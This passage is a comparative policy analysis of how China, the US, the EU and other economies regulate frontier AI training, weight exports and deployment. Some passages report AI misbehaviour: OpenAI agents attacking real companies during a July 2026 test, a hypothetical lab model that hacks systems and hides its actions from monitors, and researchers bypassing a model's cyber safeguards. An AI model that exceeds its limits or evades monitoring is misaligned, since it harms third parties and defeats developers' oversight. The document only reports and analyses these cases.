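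Registration, however, is compulsory from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect. An exporter must file before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of its Chinese owner. The ministry can add other situations later. The filing identifies both parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its expected price, as 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is listed.

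ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration duty, and thinks Beijing wants better information about exports before it decides what to license. The rule on changes of control also looks like a response to the sale of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and a Chinese security review later forced the two companies to undo the deal. A similar sale would now have to be registered, and it could need an export licence under the final catalogue.

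Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to confuse registering with getting a licence. Officials could still hold up an export by delaying or questioning the filing, as they can with China's registry for chatbots. The published rules do not show whether they have done so.

### Selling access, sending weights and publishing them

Under the draft, the same model could need an export licence, qualify for an automatic one or need none, depending on how the company delivers it.

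| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Not a controlled export |
| Puts a reduced version on phones or other devices | Not a controlled export |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Needs an ordinary licence |
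| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
| Exports weights that are already public | Exempt |

The ministry reasons that a customer who sends questions to a model in China never receives the technology. The distinction is less clear for models that run on devices, because a reduced version still has weights that someone could copy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined how far a company must reduce a model for it to qualify.

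Oddly, a company would face more delay in giving its weights to one foreign bank than in giving them to the whole world. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading, since free models have won Chinese companies users abroad and China wants to keep that advantage. The ministry says automatic licences would allow exports practically as soon as the company reports them.

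Even with an automatic licence, open-weight developers, who can now publish a model when they like, would have to report a restricted model first under the draft. Officials could also later start examining applications instead of approving them automatically. According to Akin, the automatic route applies only to restricted technologies. A developer that had trained a model on core data could not use that route to publish the weights.

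Developers may already have to register some open-weight releases. Registration is required when foreigners are allowed to use Chinese technology, which a download licence does, and the exemption is for technology that is already public. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests could mean open-weight releases. Because the controls don't apply to published weights, companies have a reason to release their largest models before the catalogue is final, so the draft could speed up the spread of the models it lists.

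More than one ministry shapes Chinese policy on open models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun to draft rules on how developers release and reuse open models. The Commerce Ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. The government could also make access harder for other countries.

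### Training on foreign servers

Like other export controls, Announcement 48 would leave companies free to train any model at home. It could still affect research because some Chinese companies use data centres abroad, where they can get chips that American controls keep out of China.

Suppose a company has trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in China and wants to do the reinforcement learning on a cluster in Malaysia. It would have to send the weights there, which is a transfer of core technology. If it owned and ran the data centre, the ministry's answers suggest it could get an automatic licence. If it rented the chips from a foreign cloud company, it might need an ordinary one. The draft would also allow automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, but a company renting chips for its own project may not qualify.

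A training run that starts from scratch is harder to classify, because the company would send its training code and the model's design to Malaysia before the model existed. Officials could say that a plan for 2.4 trillion parameters already meets the size test. But nobody could know whether the model met the ranking test until the run had finished. By then the weights would already be abroad, and bringing them back to China would not be an export.

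A company that developed methods in China for running large clusters of AI chips could also need a licence to use them abroad. The draft covers methods for connecting more than 10,000 chips, dividing work between them and continuing when some fail, if the methods meet certain performance thresholds. It also covers designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, but a Chinese company sending its design to a foreign factory for manufacture could get an automatic licence.

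The interim registration requirement covers less than the planned controls would. A company that moves its own weights to its own server abroad has not sold them, licensed them or come under foreign control, so it seems to have nothing to register unless a foreign subsidiary runs the server and needs permission to use the technology. Akin considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled.

These rules could make training abroad slower and push some of it back to China, where chips are scarcer. That would slow Chinese frontier research a little, but only as a side effect of keeping technology in the country. The rules would not slow a company that has enough chips in China.

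### Proposals to require a permit for research

The closest Chinese proposal to a research licence is in the 2023 draft law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which would create a "negative list" of AI work that requires a permit. Developers would need the permit even if they never meant to release anything, while work not on the list would need only a filing. China regulates foreign investment in a similar way, allowing companies to enter any industry that the government has not listed.

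Its main attraction is that most researchers would never have to ask permission, but that depends on what the list covers. A list of only self-replicating systems and automated cyberattacks would affect few people. An official could add one line to it covering all large general-purpose models, which would amount to licensing frontier AI.

The academy's group published a second version in April 2024. It kept the negative list but gave more help to open-source developers, which reflects how important they had become to Chinese AI. A rival group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law had published its own draft the month before. That draft would put extra duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, and would rely more on risk assessment and supervision than on permits. Neither draft has legal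 force, but the scholars involved advise the government, and their disagreement shows that requiring a permit for research was a respectable position.

The government has moved slowly on a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article provides for state support of algorithm research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, but it does not require a permit.

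In November 2026 the Chinese authorities announced further AI legislation, along with standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement itself imposes no restrictions. Because the life cycle includes design and training, the standards could set requirements for work that the 2023 generative AI measures exempt. But if the drafters repeat the exemption for systems that the public cannot use, a laboratory's most capable internal model could remain outside the new rules as well.

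## What the United States restricts

An American company can train a model of any size without getting the federal government's permission or notifying it. Binding federal rules mainly limit which foreign companies can get American chips. For 18 days in June 2026, they also limited which foreigners could use two American models.

### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

The closest thing to a federal rule on frontier training was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations, including planned runs, along with how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report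 it.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and it gave no one the power to stop a training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

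At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

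Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that previously needed none. The Commerce Department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

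Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Export regulations let it require a licence when military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might obtain a controlled item.

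The second ground fits Lutnick's order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how dangerous the Amazon discovery was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the companies unlocked only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

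The administration lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government computing power, staff to help with testing, and earlier access to its most capable models.

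S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and did not need to. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

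### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive depended on the idea that a company exports a model when a foreigner sends it a question. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that a foreign customer who only uses cloud software remotely does not receive an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

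Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version does not, even though a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer it. Someone using Fable gets even less, because the weights stay on Anthropic's machines.

The department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories could train rival models on a model's answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. That risk would justify limits on suspicious bulk users better than a ban on all foreigners.

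A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, so a court may never decide whether he had the power to issue it.

### Why the directive was a limit on access

Lutnick restricted who could use two finished models. He did not limit the size of Anthropic's next training run, inspect its experiments or require a licence for its research. Anthropic's American employees could keep using both models to build its next model.

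The order still affected research indirectly. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use Mythos 5 in their work. A permanent order would also have cut the revenue that pays for training. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the order left American engineers free to test the model, so it offered almost no protection against the model escaping during testing.

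The episode also gave companies a reason to consult the government before a release, although the law does not require it. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners. Mayer Brown reports that another developer said on 26 June that it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to.

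### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

"Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence in general, not AI that surpasses humans. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

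The companies promised four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so on paper the accord applies to more frontier research than any federal law does and directly addresses the kind of accident OpenAI had in July.

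But Congress did not pass the accord, no agency oversees it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Each company can choose its own auditor, because the accord sets no common testing method. The signatories promised to fix problems, but they did not promise to stop training while they do so. The Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for deception if it falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, but that would not make unsafe training illegal.

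Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He praised the companies' "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord allows for turning its promises into law later, but sets no date.

His other statements on AI oversight are mixed. Two weeks before the signing, Axios reported that he had rejected guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. At the signing he vowed never to stifle the industry, but he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force can coordinate federal agencies, but a president cannot give it the power to license training, because Congress has not granted that power.

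### Chip controls as a limit on Chinese research

The United States openly tries to restrict frontier research in China. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment there. BIS has sometimes loosened the policy. In January 2026, for example, it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of normally refusing them.

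Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia, which left a large gap in the controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the remote-access gap on 16 November. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says it wants to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places.

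BIS measures that power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s.

At 30 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take the following times to finish a training run:

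| Training run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty | 52 days |
| 2 × 10^25, about the largest known Chinese run by October 2026 | 2.8 years |
| 10^26, the threshold in Biden's order | 14 years |

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a modest model, but not enough to compete at the frontier. It may also be able to rent several smaller clusters, because BIS counts data centres together only if they are linked. These would be awkward for one large training run but would suit small experiments.

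The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre in Brazil that bought its chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future chips. Exporters must ask data centres who ultimately owns their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

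BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A separate exemption covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media. That leaves some room for evasion, since buyers can also use the same chips to train language models.

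In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, says the rule will help protect America's lead in AI. The rule should make large training runs harder for Chinese companies, which probably rented chips abroad because they didn't have enough good ones at home. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many chips smugglers deliver. The rule doesn't stop companies from training on Chinese chips.

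The new rule could also conflict with China's draft export controls. A Chinese company renting a large cluster in Malaysia might need Chinese government permission to send its model weights there, and the data centre would need US government permission to serve the company.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed BIS's export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The two countries have taken almost opposite approaches. China's draft would control many transfers of weights but let companies sell foreigners access to their models. The Trump administration restricted foreigners' access to two models in June, and in November it abolished the only control written specifically for weights.

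### State laws before and after release

States have put more duties on American developers than the federal government has. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Illinois lawmakers have addressed frontier AI in SB 315. The main duties in California and New York apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations.

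| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Before release | Publish a safety framework; report on each new frontier model by the time it is released; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework |
| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
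| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| State approval for training | Not required | Not required |

California comes closest to regulating research, because the risk summaries it requires from companies cover models the public never sees. The state can learn that a company considers an internal system dangerous, but SB 53 gives the state no power to switch the system off, and a company that follows its published framework can keep training.

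California's incident rule is also narrow. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July 2026, so that part of the law would not have required a report. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it does not apply during tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

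New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have gone further by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Even the original ban applied only to release, so a developer could have continued to train the model and use it internally.

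### Federal pre-emption and the new Congress

Congress could replace these state laws with a weaker federal standard, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to use broadband funding to pressure states. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so developers have to obey these laws unless Congress passes a statute overriding them or a judge rules against the state.

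The federal bills on frontier AI range from Senator Warner's, which would only give officials access to models, to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt large training runs and later license them. None had become law by the election of 3 November 2026.

Democrats won both chambers in that election, but the result has not yet changed what developers may do. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill still pending then will expire, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bill. It would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

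The first practical change will be that Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and subpoena documents, including records of the June directive. Law firms already expected tougher oversight of chip exports when BIS issued its November rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both parties have pressed for closer scrutiny of those exports, so stricter limits on China may be easier to pass than limits on American laboratories. A Democratic majority could also refuse to pass a pre-emption bill, which would leave California's and New York's laws in place and would not require Trump's signature.

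## What the European Union and other large economies restrict

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union imposes binding safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Some of these duties begin while a model is still in training, but developers don't need the EU's permission to start a training run. The AI Act of 2024 is essentially a product safety law, so most of it applies only if a company brings a model to the European market.

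Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk uses and banning systems that generate non-consensual intimate images (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They did not change the compute threshold for frontier models or the exemptions for research.

### The two research exemptions

*Article 2* of the Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

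A company that trains a commercial model can't easily use the scientific exemption, because it also plans to sell the result. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) compares the exemption's wording with EU chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product development. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, but using AI to build a better commercial model would not. The analogy is not binding, and EU data protection law supports a broader reading because it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research.

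The exemption for early work matters more to frontier developers because it applies whatever the purpose of the research. Lawyers disagree about when it ends. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that it can end when employees start using a system in their work, even if nobody outside the company has access, because under the Act a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would now apply during such a period if some of the employees using the system were in the EU.

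The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company builds them.

### The 10^25 presumption and the duty to notify

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. *Article 51* presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold when technological change makes the number outdated.

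According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. The second condition matters because a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H800s could perform 10^25 operations in about four days. If the two weeks began only when a model crossed the threshold, a developer could finish a run of that size before the notice was due.

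Developers do not have to wait for a reply before training. In the notification, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. Developers of open-weight models are excused from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Safety duties and the Code of Practice

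The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks

The word "development" brings at least some research under the Act. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for work before release. The most natural reading is that the duties cover training a model that the company intends to put on the European market, while experiments that never lead to a product remain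 exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Companies may sign it or show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

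Several of the Code's measures apply before release. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, with lighter tests at set points during training, such as after a certain amount of compute. They treat the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Each signatory's reports to the AI Office describe how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any help from other AI systems. These reports would give the Commission some information about internal use that American federal law does not require companies to report.

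Under Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, signatories "only proceed with the development" of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to a duty to pause research. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge the result, though it would need access to the evidence and enough technical staff to understand it.

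The Code also sets short deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

### What the Commission can order

The rules for frontier models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, only the Commission enforces these rules, through the AI Office, so a company doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators.

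The Commission can demand a developer's documents and evaluate the model. It has drafted detailed procedures for these evaluations, including how to choose independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to do three things:

- comply with the general duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation
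- take measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers suitable measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing a "request" under Article 93. Under the Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation in California. The same limit applies to developers that break the safety duties, give the Commission misleading information or deny it access to a model.

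These powers are considerable but slow to use. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to restrict two models. The European procedure protects companies better from arbitrary decisions, but it is badly suited to stopping an agent that is already attacking other computers.

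A recall would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### A dangerous model still inside a laboratory

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas using 5 × 10^25 operations. Its tests show that the model can break into computer systems and hide its actions from monitors. The company decides not to release the model for now, but its engineers use it to help build the next one.

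If the company had intended to sell the model in Europe, it should already have notified the Commission. The Commission could demand the test results, evaluate the model and ask for measures such as better security or tighter limits on what the model may do inside the company. Article 93 doesn't list the measures, so the Commission could try to include a halt to training. The company would probably reply that the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall a model all concern the market, and that legislators would have said so if they had also wanted the Commission to be able to stop research. Both readings are plausible, but the company's fits better with a product safety law.

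If the company had never intended to sell the model in Europe, the Commission would need another legal connection. Use of the model by employees in Paris or Dublin could provide one, because the company might then be putting a system into service for its own use in the Union. The company could object that the duties for general-purpose models begin when it places a model on the market, not when it puts a system into service.

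Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, supports the Commission here. It treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles, so this argument is reasonable but not certain.

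If all the users were in California, the connection would be weaker still. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union. Pistillo suggests that this could include an automated research system whose results the company shares with its European staff. But the Commission's power over some research results in Paris would not clearly extend to the model in Texas. If no results reached Europe, the Commission would have no basis for acting.

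The Commission would also struggle to pressure the company through its other products. Article 93 concerns the model that creates the risk, so it doesn't obviously let the Commission withdraw a company's chatbot because of a different model kept in a laboratory. A company could therefore avoid most of the Act by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe, while still earning money from other models there.

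In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked real companies during a test. The Act may also fail to cover such an incident, because it exempts testing before release unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count.

### Which other countries host frontier training

Most frontier training takes place at American and Chinese companies. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London, although its parent company is American and can run the training in other countries. France has Mistral, whose models are usually less capable than the leading ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

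| Economy | Main rule | Compute trigger | Effect on research | Developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | 10^25 | Some duties during training; no permit | Mistral, near the frontier |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | Risk management across a system's life; no permit | Several, below the frontier |
| Japan | Promotion law of 2025 | None | Public support for research | Smaller models |
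| India | Guidelines of 2025 | None | None | Smaller models |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | None | Voluntary testing | Google DeepMind |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, not yet law | None | Would exempt work before release | None near the frontier |
| Canada | No frontier AI law | None | None | Cohere, below the frontier |

A country with no frontier developer can't stop a frontier training run by regulating its own companies. It can only set conditions for selling in its market and hope that developers change their research to keep its customers. This works best for a large market such as the EU, but it can fail even there. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. European companies lost access to the models, but Meta continued to train them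 in the United States.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only to systems that meet a compute threshold, set by enforcement decree at 10^26 operations. The systems must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions.

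Korean developers are unlikely to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations soon. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the country's largest models, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train it on about 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The rule therefore applies mainly to foreign companies with Korean customers.

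The law covers companies that develop AI and provide it to others, so it is unclear whether it applies to a model that stays inside a laboratory. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer would have more reason to worry about its reputation in Korea than about the fine.

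### Japan and India

Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote the research, development and use of AI. The law creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. The law sets no fines or compute threshold, and it doesn't give the government power to stop a training run. Japanese companies such as NTT and Preferred Networks train their own models, but they are much smaller than the leading American ones.

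India's AI Governance Guidelines, which its technology ministry published in November 2025, do not restrict research. They recommend relying mostly on existing laws, such as those on data protection and online content, and include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. They also propose an expert committee and an AI safety institute to study risks. Indian developers such as Sarvam AI concentrate on models for Indian languages, and the government subsidises their computing power.

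India did once try to restrict release. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or insufficiently tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advice with a version without the permission requirement. The original advice had doubtful legal force and would have left companies free to train any model.

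### The United Kingdom

Britain has more frontier AI expertise than any other country in this group except perhaps France, but it has no law specifically for frontier models. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and study how well safeguards work. Developers give the institute access by agreement, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay the release of one that fails its tests.

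Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models, but its government has not passed them. A British law could affect frontier research directly, because it would apply to Google DeepMind's staff and offices in London. Google could respond by moving the most sensitive work to California, which gives the government a reason to prefer voluntary cooperation.

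Britain has one binding control on who owns AI companies, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers of certain AI businesses to get government approval. Ministers can use it to stop foreign buyers from acquiring technology, but it doesn't limit which models existing owners may train.

### Brazil and Canada

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's Act, it would ban some uses of AI and place stricter duties on high-risk ones. It also has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but sets no compute threshold. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais, or 2 percent of their Brazilian turnover, for each violation. The Senate's version exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Because Brazil has no frontier developer, the bill would affect frontier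 research only if foreign companies changed their models to suit Brazilian customers.

Canada came closer to regulating development itself. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have covered companies that designed or developed AI systems for international or interprovincial trade, as well as those that offered them to customers. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

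Canada has a safety institute and a voluntary code for generative AI, but neither can stop a training run. Its best-known developer, Cohere in Toronto, makes models for businesses and doesn't try to match the largest American systems. So even the lapsed bill would have done little to slow frontier research, unless an American company had moved its research to Canada.

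## Whether one country can restrict research without the others

The usual objection to restricting frontier research in one country is that a rival will take the lead. This matters most for the United States, because Brazil and Canada have no lead to lose, and China, which trails, would fall further behind if it slowed down alone. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the American lead, how long the restriction lasts, and how much Chinese developers rely on American models.

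### How far Chinese models trail American ones

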